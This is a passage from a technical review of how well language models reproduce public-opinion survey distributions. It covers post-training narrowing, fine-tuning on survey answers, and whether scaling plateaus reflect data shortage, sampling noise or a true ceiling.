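The chat model identifies the majority answer every time, and its correlation with people's answers is 0.89, compared with 0.45 for the base model. But its average distance from people's answers is larger, at 0.30 versus 0.20. The chat model is therefore better at identifying which answer most people prefer, but less accurate about how many prefer it. Kim and Baek's result and the evidence of narrowing can both be right, even for the same model.

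### Restoring the spread

Adding randomness when a model chooses its words does little to widen the spread of its answers. The usual control is temperature, a number that divides the differences between the model's scores for possible next tokens before the scores are converted into probabilities. On some tasks, Jang and colleagues found a difference of 14 between the scores of GPT-4o's top two options. Reducing that to 0.85, which gives a 70–30 split, would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's service allows at most 2.

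Varying the prompt works better. When Jang and colleagues randomly changed the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the personal description, the distance from the survey fell from 0.46 to 0.36. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also came closer to the real ones, so the added variation was not just noise.

Sorensen and colleagues changed the training with a method called Spectrum Tuning, which starts from a base model and uses more than 40 sources of varied answers, including opinion data. Each training example describes a task and then lists many answers from the same person or the same distribution. Training counts only the model's errors in predicting the answers. Because the same task can have different answers, the model makes the smallest errors overall by matching how often each answer occurs.

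The models were tested on data sources left out of training. The table shows the results for GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of WVS and Pew questions. The measure is Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence, and lower is better.

| Model | Base | Ordinary assistant | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
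| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across seven datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning did better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, about as well in 10 and worse in one. Most of its advantage over ordinary assistants therefore comes from avoiding the damage their post-training does, and a smaller part comes from improving on the base model. The comparison also puts the assistants at a disadvantage, because it uses the probabilities they assign to the options instead of asking them for percentages.

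The effect of ordinary post-training is clearer in a second test, in which models predicted individual WVS respondents' answers from their earlier ones. The Gemma assistant was almost as accurate as the base model (40.4% against 42.1%) but far too confident. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.223, compared with 0.015 for the base model and 0.006 after Spectrum Tuning. However, models trained with Spectrum Tuning generally do worse than ordinary assistants on standard tests of ability.

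*Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models to give answers in the proportions stated in the prompt. When those proportions were unequal, the training removed 47% of the excess error, while the best method that changed only how the model samples its answers removed 14%. Such training could help an assistant act on a good estimate of public opinion, but it would not improve the estimate.

### Could post-training explain a plateau?

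If developers narrow the answers of each new commercial model in a similar way, agreement with divided populations could level off even as the base models continue to improve. Some evidence supports this. Ziems and colleagues found that base models' errors on WVS questions fell steadily with training compute, and the experiments on Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 show that post-training can undo part of a base model's match to a distribution. But on SimBench, post-trained models improved more with size than base models did, and in the tests by Grief-Albert and colleagues, the larger Olmo base model was no better than the smaller one at answering as a participant.

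Narrowing does not easily explain the signs so far that commercial models are levelling off. Liu and colleagues found little improvement for Vietnam between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but they asked the models for percentages, the method that narrowing affects least. Wightman and colleagues found no improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, but they used only each model's most frequent answer, so the spread of answers could not directly affect the score. Post-training could still have changed which answer was most frequent.

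Narrowing is a more plausible explanation for a plateau in studies that treat repeated answers as a simulated population. To test it, researchers would need to compare the sampled answers and stated percentages of base and post-trained versions of successive models. Grief-Albert and colleagues point out that developers do not release the base versions of their leading models, so only open models currently allow this test.

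## Training models directly on survey answers

Fine-tuning (further training) on survey answers leaves a model's size almost unchanged. If a modest amount of survey data makes a small model's answers match a population's much more closely, then the model's size was not causing the mismatch.

A model may do well on this test by learning patterns in the survey answers rather than the culture behind them. If it has seen how 46 countries answer a question, it can predict a 47th country's answers fairly well by repeating their average. It can also learn habits such as how often people choose the first option. Careful researchers therefore leave whole countries, questions or surveys out of the training data and test the model on those.

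Small models fine-tuned on survey answers match surveys more closely than much larger models without that training. But much of the gain comes from learning how people in general answer, and training on one population can worsen the match with another.

### Small models catch up with larger ones

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained four base models on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. For each question, the models learned the response distributions of 22 groups of Americans, such as people in the South. Like most researchers in this area, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small number of added ones.

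They then tested the models on about 500 Pew questions from surveys left out of the training data, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different institution runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the groups' answers, where lower is better.

| Model | Pew, before training | Pew, after | GSS, before training | GSS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
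| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

After training, every 7B model matched the survey more closely than the 70B model had before training. The 70B model improved least on both tests because it started closest. It was still the best after training, only barely on the Pew questions but by a clearer margin on the GSS, so a larger or newer model may do better on an unfamiliar survey.

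Some of the improvement probably comes from learning the answer format. A uniform guess scores 0.178 on the Pew questions, hardly worse than Llama 2 7B before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may partly teach base models to use option letters to express information they already contained.

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on WVS answers, and the differences between models also shrank. They scored agreement as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The models' average scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.77 before training and from 0.80 to 0.83 afterwards. Three sizes of a Qwen model ended at 0.801 (7B), 0.826 (14B) and 0.822 (32B), so agreement did not rise steadily with size.

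Ziaei trained two assistants on 15 WVS questions and had them predict individual respondents' answers to six others. Qwen 3.5 9B improved from 38.4% to 53.0% correct, and the 70B assistant Tulu 3 from 49.7% to 57.9%. The smaller model gained more, but ended up only as accurate as always giving each question's most common answer. The descriptions of respondents also made the task easier, because they included value scores that the WVS computes partly from two of the six test questions.

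### Whether more survey data keeps helping

Suh and colleagues also trained the three smaller models on parts of the data. Training on a random quarter of it produced 72% to 78% of the full improvement, but the distance kept falling as they added data, up to the full dataset. On logarithmic axes, each model's results lay near a straight line, and the slopes were similar.

Extending the line for Mistral 7B, they estimate that 25 times as much data would lower its distance from 0.096 to 0.07. These two figures imply

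distance ≈ 0.096 × m^(−0.098),

where m is the amount of data as a multiple of the full dataset. Each doubling then removes about 7% of the remaining distance. The noise floor, which Suh and colleagues estimated by drawing new samples from the real respondents, is 0.031. Reaching it would take on the order of 100,000 times as much data, far more than any survey programme could supply. The estimate is very rough, because it extends a fourfold range of data a long way. More varied questions might also help more than further questions from the same panel.

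*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) tests a much wider range of training set sizes, from 11 to about 1.46 million WVS answers, on four models of at most 4 billion parameters. It concludes that fine-tuning can correct answers that are too uniform or too varied. However, it splits training and validation data by respondent, so both contain the same questions, and a good result could come entirely from learning those particular questions.

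### New countries and new questions

Cao and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these possibilities. They trained models on 46 countries' answers to 150 questions, and left out eight African countries, 11 countries with medium GDP, and a block of questions mostly about politics. As a control, they replaced the country in each test prompt with a randomly chosen one. The table shows the agreement scores for the post-trained version of Llama 3 8B.

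| Test | Before training | After, random country named | After, correct country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| African countries, training questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Medium-GDP countries, training questions | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |

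Average agreement across the five tests rose from 0.613 to 0.823, but it also reached 0.786 when the prompt named a random country. About four-fifths of the gain therefore did not depend on the prompt naming the right country. In the other six models, this share ranged from about half to nine-tenths.

Training made the models more sensitive to which country was named. Naming the correct country instead of a random one raised agreement by at most 0.014 before training and by 0.015 to 0.037 afterwards. Among the Qwen models, this effect was larger at 14B and 32B than at 7B, although the 32B model did no better than the 14B one.

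The African countries did nearly as well as the medium-GDP ones with this model, so a country can benefit even if none of its answers are in the training data. But this is partly because the training data included dozens of other countries' answers to the same questions. On new questions, the 46 training countries scored no higher than the African ones. If the model had learned much about each training country's outlook from 150 of its answers, it would probably have predicted that country's other answers better.

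The model also seems to have learned some details of the questionnaire itself. When Cao and colleagues shuffled the answer options, agreement fell by 0.061 and 0.075 on the training questions, but by only 0.022 to 0.024 on the new ones. They regard the drop as small compared with the benefit of fine-tuning, but it is larger than the benefit of naming the correct country.

For the three Qwen models, new questions were harder on Wasserstein distance but mostly not on Jensen–Shannon divergence. Fine-tuning also helped the models on an unfamiliar survey. On questions from Pew's international surveys, Llama 3's agreement rose from 0.617 to 0.767 for ten of the training countries and from 0.613 to 0.755 for the medium-GDP countries.

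Fine-tuned models also do better on familiar material in other fields. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) uses 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Fine-tuning improved the match with people's answers by 26% in entirely new studies, and by 71% in new conditions of studies that the model had partly seen. Ziaei also cites 2023 work by Kim and Lee, in which a fine-tuned model predicted Americans' opinions well for years when a survey had omitted a question, but less well for questions that the survey had never asked.

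The evidence that models learn about groups is better for groups within the United States. Suh and colleagues checked whether a prompt that named the right group gave better predictions than one that named another group. Their Llama 2 7B model was fine-tuned on answers from people at only two levels of education, but its predictions for other levels differed in roughly the way real answers do, with neighbouring levels most alike. Without fine-tuning, the model's predictions did not show this pattern. For age groups absent from the training data, fine-tuning closed about 45% of the gap between the original model and the noise floor, compared with 47% for the groups in the data. All the groups were American, though, and their opinions probably differ less than those of people in Egypt and Sweden.

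Leaving a survey wave out of training would test whether a model can follow changes in opinion. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen3-14B on two surveys and evaluates it on waves outside the training data. Wave 8 of the WVS will allow a similar test.

### Gains for one population, losses for another

A small amount of training can simply push all of a model's answers in one direction. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked models to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10 while answering as 63 types of people from the United States, Slovakia and China, defined by country, sex, age and education. For each of two models, they picked the five types it matched worst and trained it on about 1,000 of those types' most common answers to questions unrelated to religion.

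For Bielik, an 11B Polish model, the five worst-matched types before training were all American. The model apparently learned to give higher ratings for every group, rather than applying what it learned from other topics to religion. The average Wasserstein distance fell by 16.8% for the American groups and by 10.4% for the Slovak groups, who are about as religious as the Americans, but it rose by 50.2% for the Chinese groups. After training, the five worst-matched types were all elderly Chinese people.

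Qwen3-4B had the opposite problem of exaggerating how religious Chinese people are. Training on Chinese answers made this worse, increasing its average distance from the five Chinese target groups by 13.9%. The larger model therefore improved while the smaller one got worse, but Czolgowski and Iyasele point out that the two also differed in post-training, number of training examples and initial error. The comparison also uses only one test question, so it is weak evidence about the effect of model size. It is better evidence that an average over all groups can hide large increases in error for some groups, because neither model's average change across the other 58 types was statistically significant.

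In Ziaei's experiment, Tulu 3 predicted 60.9% of Nigerian answers correctly after training on the WVS, compared with 53.1% of American ones, but it lost much more of the variation among Nigerians. The standard deviation of its predictions was only 11% of the real one for Nigerians, compared with 73% for Americans, so it was giving almost every Nigerian the same answer. Ideal single guesses would keep 31% of the real standard deviation on average, so the model was apparently not using some of the differences between people that the descriptions did contain.

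Raising the temperature to 1 to make answers more random did not solve this problem, as it left the distance from the real distributions unchanged. Ziaei also tried reinforcement learning on Qwen 3.5 9B, with a reward for answers that were common in the respondent's country. This reduced the spread of answers to 21% of the human level, because a model gets the highest reward by always giving the most common answer. Suh et al. and Cao et al. avoided that incentive by training on the whole response distribution.

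### Training on conversations instead of survey answers

Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, trained smaller models on simulated conversations instead of survey answers, so the models could not have memorised the questionnaire from this training. Llama 3.1 70B played both sides of these everyday conversations, such as a meeting in a teahouse in Suzhou. The training data also included explanations of what each speaker intended and how this related to cultural expectations. The researchers then gave the models descriptions of real respondents from Britain, China, Germany, Japan and Mexico and asked them 44 WVS questions. The table shows the average KL divergence from the survey answers, where lower is better.

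| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.608 | 0.593 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.632 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | 0.511 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.575 | 0.532 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.596 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.482 | 0.488 |

Larger Llama models gained more, but the largest Qwen model gained nothing. To check whether any extra training would have helped, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych also trained Llama 3.1 8B on conversations about mathematics. This reduced its divergence to 0.582, a drop about a fifth as large as the one from training on cultural conversations. The rest of the improvement seems to depend on the social content of the cultural conversations.

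The instructions for generating the conversations drew on Hofstede's dimensions and the Inglehart–Welzel map, so the conversations were not entirely independent of survey research. A 70B model generated them, so training may have transferred knowledge from a larger model to the smaller ones. The experiment did not include any country with little text online, for which the large model might have little knowledge to transfer.

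### Describing real respondents' values

Survey answers can also help without changing the model's parameters. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) used individual WVS respondents' answers to the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map to create short descriptions of each person's values. A model then answered other WVS questions as each of these people, and the researchers averaged its answers.

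The researchers tested 12 models on ten countries, most of them at the edges of the cultural map, including Ghana, Jordan, Moldova and Sweden. Describing people's values in the prompt gave more accurate national averages than naming the country or describing people's age, education and other social traits. The error fell most for under-represented countries such as Ghana, which narrowed the gap in accuracy between them and Britain. Larger models tended to do better with descriptions of values or social traits, but size had no clear effect when the prompt only named the country. A larger model may therefore be better at predicting what a person with given values would say, even if it is little better at estimating how common those values are in Ghana.

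Adding respondents improved results quickly at first, then made little difference. The method still requires surveying the population, and the test questions come from the same survey, so the method fills in missing answers rather than replacing fieldwork.

The simulated answers were also less varied than real ones. Raising the temperature spreads them out, but it usually shifts the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues correct for this with

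q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × exp(β × r_k),

where p_k is the model's original probability for option k, r_k is the option's position on the scale, T is the temperature, and β is the value that restores the original average. Suppose a model gives four options 5%, 80%, 14% and 1%, an average of 2.11. A temperature of 3 alone would raise the average to 2.29. With the correction, the shares become about 24%, 48%, 21% and 7%, and the average is still 2.11.

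For each question, the researchers chose the temperature using only the other questions. The calibrated answers came much closer to the human level of variety. But calibration cannot correct a wrong average, and it adds no information about the country.

### Behaviour outside the survey

Most of these experiments test the trained models on another set of survey questions. Cao and colleagues note that their models are useful only for predicting response distributions, and that they did not test whether the training improves a model for general use. CultureLLM (2024), an early method, was intended for wider use. It involved training a separate model for each culture on reworded WVS questions and testing it on tasks such as detecting offensive language.

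In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate set of LoRA parameters on WVS data for each of ten cultures, then had the models judge whether texts in the culture's language were offensive. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed offensive texts and false alarms.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Score before | Score after | Unusable answers before | Unusable answers after |
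|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 23.8 | 27.2 | 20.1% | 14.7% |
| Post-trained | 30.0 | 28.0 | 21.2% | 10.8% |

The base model improved, especially in Arabic and Korean, but it also gave fewer unusable answers. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that WVS training made the models better at following instructions without necessarily improving their grasp of cultural values. The post-trained model's score fell even though it gave half as many unusable answers. Its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, also fell, from 45.4 to 42.8.

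If each version had learned something specific to its culture, the Korean version should have been best at judging Korean texts, and so on. For the post-trained Llama, a culture's own version scored on average only 76% as high as the best version on that culture's texts. The figure was 81% for Gemma 2 9B and 92% for Qwen2.5 7B. Adding short stories about everyday manners in each culture raised these figures to 89% for Llama, 83% for Gemma and 94% for Qwen. Llama had therefore learned little that was specific to one culture from the survey answers alone, at least for this task. But judging whether a post is offensive is only loosely related to most WVS questions, so a model might do badly at it and still have learned something about a country's values.

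## Does a plateau show a ceiling or a shortage of data?

Because fine-tuning can lift a small model above much larger ones, the level at which larger models stop improving is not necessarily the best a language model can do. Still, agreement has levelled off in some comparisons, and some researchers argue that models trained on text will keep misrepresenting certain groups. The argument from a plateau to a ceiling goes like this:

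1. Agreement with a population has stopped rising as models have grown.
2. Developers have increased scale and relevant text enough that any further rise would have appeared.
3. Neither faults in measurement nor post-training explain why agreement has stopped rising.
4. There must therefore be a limit that more scale and more text of the same kind would not remove.

No published study appears to establish all three premises for any population. For under-represented countries, there is more evidence for a shortage of text than for a ceiling, though nobody has tested the shortage explanation directly on survey answers.

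Even the plateaus are uncertain, because a real gain can fail to reach statistical significance. Agreement with China and Germany barely changed between the 14B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5, and agreement with Vietnam barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But in the tests by Liu and colleagues, a gain of 0.032 on 144 questions was not significant, although it would close nearly a fifth of the gap between Qwen2.5 72B's default answers and a perfect match with China. To show that agreement has levelled off, a researcher would need enough questions and models to rule out a gain of that size. In the controlled experiment by Ziems and colleagues, the error fell with training compute in all 17 countries and territories.

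### Why a short range of compute can hide a ceiling

One extra constant adds a ceiling to a scaling law:

L = E + A × C^(−a),

where L is the error, C is the training compute, and A and a describe the part of the error that compute removes. As C grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the error approaches E. A ceiling on agreement is thus a floor under the error. If E is zero, the law is a straight line on logarithmic axes. If E is positive, the line gradually flattens.

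Held and colleagues use a law without this constant, as do Ziems and colleagues. Its predicted error always tends to zero as compute increases, so the lack of a ceiling in these fits is an assumption rather than a finding. Held and colleagues warn that such laws require a roughly straight trend, a wide enough range of scales, and little variation from anything except scale.

The range of scales matters a great deal when judging whether a plateau shows a ceiling. The table compares two invented scaling laws, one with no ceiling and one in which the error never falls below 0.3. In the table, x is compute relative to the smallest training run.

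| Compute (x) | No ceiling: 0.8x^(−0.10) | Ceiling: 0.3 + 0.5x^(−0.18) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.635 | 0.630 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.518 |
| 10,000 | 0.318 | 0.395 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.201 | 0.342 |

Over the first hundredfold increase, the curves differ by at most about 0.013, which is less than 3% of the error. Real results are noisier than that. If compute explained 85% of the variance, as it did for the World Values Survey, the points in this example would typically lie about 6% above or below the line, too far to show which curve was right. Estimating E from a handful of such points wouldn't help much, because a wide range of values would fit almost equally well.

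The controlled experiment covered such a hundredfold range, and the largest models use far more than a million times its smallest compute budget. A ceiling too slight to detect in the experiment could therefore already be limiting commercial models. Extending the experiment to 10²² FLOPs, or 10,000 times the smallest budget, would be enough to distinguish these two curves.

### Would 83 times the compute remove Myanmar's error?

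Ziems and colleagues make an optimistic forecast for Myanmar, where the best of their open models had an average KL divergence of 0.48. They treat the slope of −0.25 from the controlled experiment as a fall of 0.25 for every tenfold increase in compute. Dividing 0.48 by 0.25 gives 1.92, so they estimate that the error would approach zero with about 83 (10^1.92) times the compute.

In a scaling law, which is a power law, the same slope means a cut of 44% instead. Ziems and colleagues call the trend in their plots "log-linear", a term that researchers use for both kinds of line. The two readings lead to different forecasts:

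| Compute, relative to now | Error falls by 0.25 per tenfold increase | Error falls by 44% per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 83 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | −0.27 | 0.09 |

Under the power law, 83 times the compute would still leave a third of the error, and reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 8,500 times the compute. If the slope instead describes the error itself, the figure of 83 is arithmetically right, but the line would have to bend before it reached zero because a KL divergence is never negative. The data don't show where it would bend.

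Both forecasts also take a slope from small models trained on one web corpus and apply it to the starting error of an open model trained on different text. Neither forecast allows for a ceiling, so neither is evidence against one. Ziems and colleagues advise readers to treat their extrapolations as rough magnitudes, although they also cite work in which a scaling law extended to 300 times the compute was off by as little as 0.2%.

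Their forecast for a long-running panel study of Americans is much more pessimistic. The best open model, Yi 1.5 34B, predicted 65% of answers correctly. They estimate that another five percentage points would take more than 1,000 times the compute, and that accuracy would not exceed 77% on current trends. Slow improvement can make a level of accuracy impractical to reach even if no ceiling rules it out.

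### Sampling noise

A survey's noise floor limits how well even a perfect model can score. For KL divergence, its size follows from a standard statistical test. If n is the number of respondents and K the number of options, then 2n times the divergence averages about K − 1 when the model is exactly right. The expected divergence of a perfect model is therefore about

(K − 1) / (2n).

| Respondents | Four options | Ten options |
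|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 1,200 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

Sampling adds this amount to every model's expected error. The approximation is rough for small groups, and the true figure is lower when hardly anyone chooses some of the options.

Ziems and colleagues accepted groups with as few as 30 respondents, so measured error for such groups cannot approach zero, however much compute is used. Even a perfect model would have an error of about 0.05 on a four-option question and about 0.15 on a ten-point scale. The second figure is nearly the same as the power law's forecast for Myanmar at 83 times the compute.

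A noise floor can look like a ceiling on a graph. Suppose a model's real error halves at each step, from 0.40 to 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. If noise adds 0.05 to each measurement, a researcher would see 0.45, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. The improvement would appear to slow from 44% to 33% per step, even though the real error kept halving. Subtracting the noise floor before fitting a scaling law would remove most of this effect.

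Sampling noise matters much less when researchers compare models with whole countries. With 1,200 respondents, it lowers the agreement score that Liu and colleagues use by at most about 0.01. GPT-5 scored 0.13 to 0.17 below a perfect match with Vietnam when the prompt named the country, so sampling noise explains very little of that gap.

### The age of the survey

Opinions change after a survey's interviews are done. Suppose that 40% of a population agreed with a statement in 2017 and 48% agree today. On a yes-or-no question, a model that gives today's share would score 0.92 for agreement with the 2017 survey, while a model eight years out of date would score 1. As developers train models on newer text, agreement with an old survey could level off or even fall while the models get better at describing current opinion.

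Liu and colleagues compared the default answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with the three latest waves of the WVS, using 75 questions that all three waves share. Both models agreed most with wave 7, the most recent. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the people who supply feedback in post-training hold present-day views, and because the spread of mobile internet and social media has made recent opinion more accessible than older opinion.

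The comparison covers only countries where a model's agreement was within 0.02 of the average-country baseline. If Liu and colleagues selected these countries using wave 7, as seems likely, the selection may bias the comparison towards that wave. Wave 7 results may also appear in the training text. Wave 8 would help to separate these explanations, because models that follow current opinion should match it better than wave 7, while models that have memorised published results should match wave 7 better.

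The survey's age matters less when a prompt asks a model to predict the results of a survey from a stated year, because a model that has learned how opinion has changed could adjust for the date. It can't do this for its default answers, because the prompt doesn't give a year.

### Prompts, sampling and post-training

How researchers collect answers can affect a score more than the survey's limits do. Libovický measured the KL divergence between Mistral 7B's answers and Americans' answers. When the model reasoned before answering, the divergence was 0.26 with random sampling and 1.95 when the model always chose the most probable token. Among human populations, the divergence ranged from 0.07 between the United States and Britain to 0.44 between Germany and Iran.

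The measures can also move in opposite directions. When Llama 3 8B gave only a number, switching to random sampling reduced the mean squared difference between its answers and Americans' answers from 0.098 to 0.073, but raised the KL divergence from 1.71 to 2.99. One study of successive models could therefore report steady progress while another, using a different measure, reports none.

A plateau is specific to the combination of model, prompt and measure that produced it. GPT-5 matched Vietnam's survey results better when the question was in Vietnamese, so its score in English did not reflect everything it had learned. Post-training narrows the spread of a model's sampled answers more than it affects the percentages the model states, so the choice of measure also matters. A researcher would need to see the same plateau across several prompts, with both sampled answers and stated percentages,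 before attributing it to a ceiling.

### How a shortage of text can look like a ceiling

Comparisons within a model family usually hold the training text fixed, so only the parameter term in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula shrinks as the model grows. Suppose the constant E is 0.05, the text term is 0.15 and the parameter term starts at 0.20, for a total error of 0.40. If each increase in size halves the parameter term, the error falls to 0.30, 0.25 and 0.225, and levels off near 0.20. More text could remove up to three-quarters of that remaining error, even though the plateau looks like a ceiling.

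A much larger corpus may still contain too little text about a country that is rarely mentioned online. In the web corpus that Ziems and colleagues examined, the names of Canada's largest cities appeared about 36 times as often as those of Myanmar's. If the mixture of text stayed the same, a developer would need a corpus about 36 times as large to mention Myanmar's cities as often as the present one mentions Canada's.

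Held and colleagues provide the best evidence of how a shortage of data affects scaling, though they studied written English rather than survey answers. They compared how well models predicted English text from ten regions. Predictions improved for every region as training compute increased, but at different rates. With each tenfold increase in compute, the prediction gap between Canadian and American English narrowed by 0.3% to 0.5%, while the gap with American English widened by 0.3% to 0.8% for Nigerian English and by 0.5% to 0.9% for Sri Lankan English.

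The number of English speakers online in each place when the texts were collected correlated with these trends at 0.82 to 0.84, but had no clear relationship with the size of the gap in the smallest models. In this experiment, models improved more slowly for populations with less text, but they kept improving. If survey answers behave the same way, a country with little text will fall further behind in relative terms without reaching a plateau, as long as both parameters and text keep growing.

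The same researchers also showed that changing the training text can change the remaining gap. They trained 85 models on each of three collections: openly licensed text, filtered web pages, and web pages plus machine-written paraphrases. With the two web-based collections, the smallest models' error on humanities questions was about 21% worse than on science and technology questions. At the largest compute budget, the difference was 12% for the filtered web pages but only 4% for the collection with paraphrases. The models had the same design and compute, so someone who had seen only the results for filtered web pages could have mistaken a property of the text for a property of language models.

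Fine-tuning can help distinguish a lack of suitable data from a lack of ability. Ziems and colleagues had found weak or uncertain gains from compute on five psychology experiments. Fine-tuned models improved with size on only one of them, which tested whether students' impatience was related to how they explored unfamiliar options. Ziems and colleagues conclude that models had lacked data suited to those students, not the capacity to represent their behaviour. Missing data explains the other four results less convincingly, but none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters.

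### Arguments for a limit that text cannot remove

If a researcher ruled out noise, prompts and post-training and still found a positive E, that value would apply to one way of training on one mixture of text. A different mixture might give a lower E. A principled limit is a stronger claim because it would hold for any text that people publish.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, come close to defending such a limit. They argue that web text rarely records who wrote it. When a passage does mention blind people or Generation Z, the writer is at least as likely to be an outsider as a member of the group. A model told to answer as a blind person will therefore tend to repeat what others say about blind people. They expect newer models to have the same problem if developers train them in the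 same way.

They tested this in 2023 with 3,200 participants in the United States, 16 identities and four models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2-Chat 7B. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group to which they did not belong. The researchers then checked which set of answers the models' answers resembled more, using six measures of similarity. When the question was what it is like to belong to the group, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in the following numbers of comparisons:

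| Identity named in the prompt | Comparisons closer to outsiders, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| White person | 23 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 |
| Non-binary person | 16 |

On topics such as immigration, where identity is relevant but does not determine the answer, the result held in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision and 15 for White people. The effect did not appear in judgment tasks, such as deciding whether a message was offensive. The problem therefore seems greatest when people describe their own lives, but most values surveys ask narrower questions.

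The explanation could also apply to countries, since much of the English text about Libya probably comes from foreigners. But it describes a fault in the training data more than a limit on what models can learn. Wang and colleagues make no claim about models trained on data that links each text to its author's identity. In their tests, replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought answers closer to those of group members, though not all the way. Training on text labeled as written by Libyans might similarly bring a model's answers closer to those of Libyans.

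They also argue that training flattens differences within groups because it rewards a model for producing the more likely text. This is less convincing for base models, because the usual training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real proportions. If 70% of writers take one view and 30% another, the model does best by predicting 70% and 30%. The flattening they observed fits better with post-training, which all four of their models had undergone.

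Another argument for a ceiling is that some people never publish their opinions. Suppose 60% of a population approves of something, but only 40% of those who write about it do. More text by the same kinds of writers will make a model's estimate of 40% more precise, but the error of 20 percentage points will remain however large the corpus becomes. This is a ceiling for text of that kind, but not for text in general, because one published opinion poll could correct the error.

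Censorship could have the same effect. Liu and colleagues describe countries that models match poorly, such as Myanmar and Egypt, as places where information is regulated or the language does not use the Latin alphabet. They did not test either explanation. Models are compared with what respondents told the interviewer, not what they privately believe. People who are afraid to write something may also be afraid to say it to an interviewer, in which case it would be missing from both the text and the survey.

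Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, defend using models to stand in for people and consider the main obstacles solvable. They accept that web text records what people say online rather than what they do in the real world, and that books and experimental data have similar limits. They also point out that survey respondents tend to give answers that make them look good, which makes the correct answer hard to establish.

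Their best evidence comes from a study by Park and colleagues, who gave a model the transcripts of long interviews with 1,052 Americans. The model predicted these people's survey answers 85% as accurately as their own answers from two weeks earlier did. So models can use personal information that public text lacks, if someone supplies it. The study doesn't show that more public text would be enough. Anthis and colleagues suggest adding emails, messages and social media posts that participants agree to share, but collecting these from a population means recruiting its members, as a survey does.

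In *Simulating Subjects*, Kozlowski and Evans (2025) list six characteristics of current models that are likely to make simulations less realistic. For example, models aren't attached to any particular time, have no body, and depend on cultures as they appear in language. Kozlowski and Evans discuss possible remedies for all six, but insist that researchers must keep checking simulations against human data. Both also contributed to the paper by Anthis and colleagues, so the two works don't independently support the optimistic view.

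Researchers disagree about how far survey answers from different countries are comparable, since people may use a ten-point scale differently or understand a word such as "democracy" differently. This is a serious problem for comparing the values behind the answers. It need not limit how closely a model matches the answers themselves, because a model could learn how Egyptians answer the Arabic questionnaire without knowing whether they mean the same thing as Swedes. *Measuring the Machine* goes further, arguing that a measuring instrument helps to create what it measures and that no test reveals a model's values independently of the prompts. On that view, a plateau is partly a result of the questionnaire, and a different questionnaire might not produce one.

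### What each explanation predicts

These explanations can produce similar curves, but they differ in what should raise measured agreement and what should make little difference.

| Explanation | Should raise agreement | Should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of data | More text from or about the population, with the same compute | More parameters with the same text |
| Sampling noise | More respondents | Any change to the model |
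| Age of the survey | New interviews, or a prompt that states the survey's year | More recent training text |
| Prompts and sampling | Another way of collecting answers from the same model | More respondents |
| Post-training | The base model, or stated percentages in place of sampled answers | More scale followed by the same post-training |
| Principled limit | Answers or private material collected from the people themselves | Any amount of published text |

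Fine-tuning a model on survey answers can't show whether a plateau reflects a limit in principle or a shortage of data, because it should help in both cases. Cao and colleagues found that it also leaves much of the error in place, especially on new questions. Adding ordinary text about a population to the training data would be more informative, provided the text contained no survey results.

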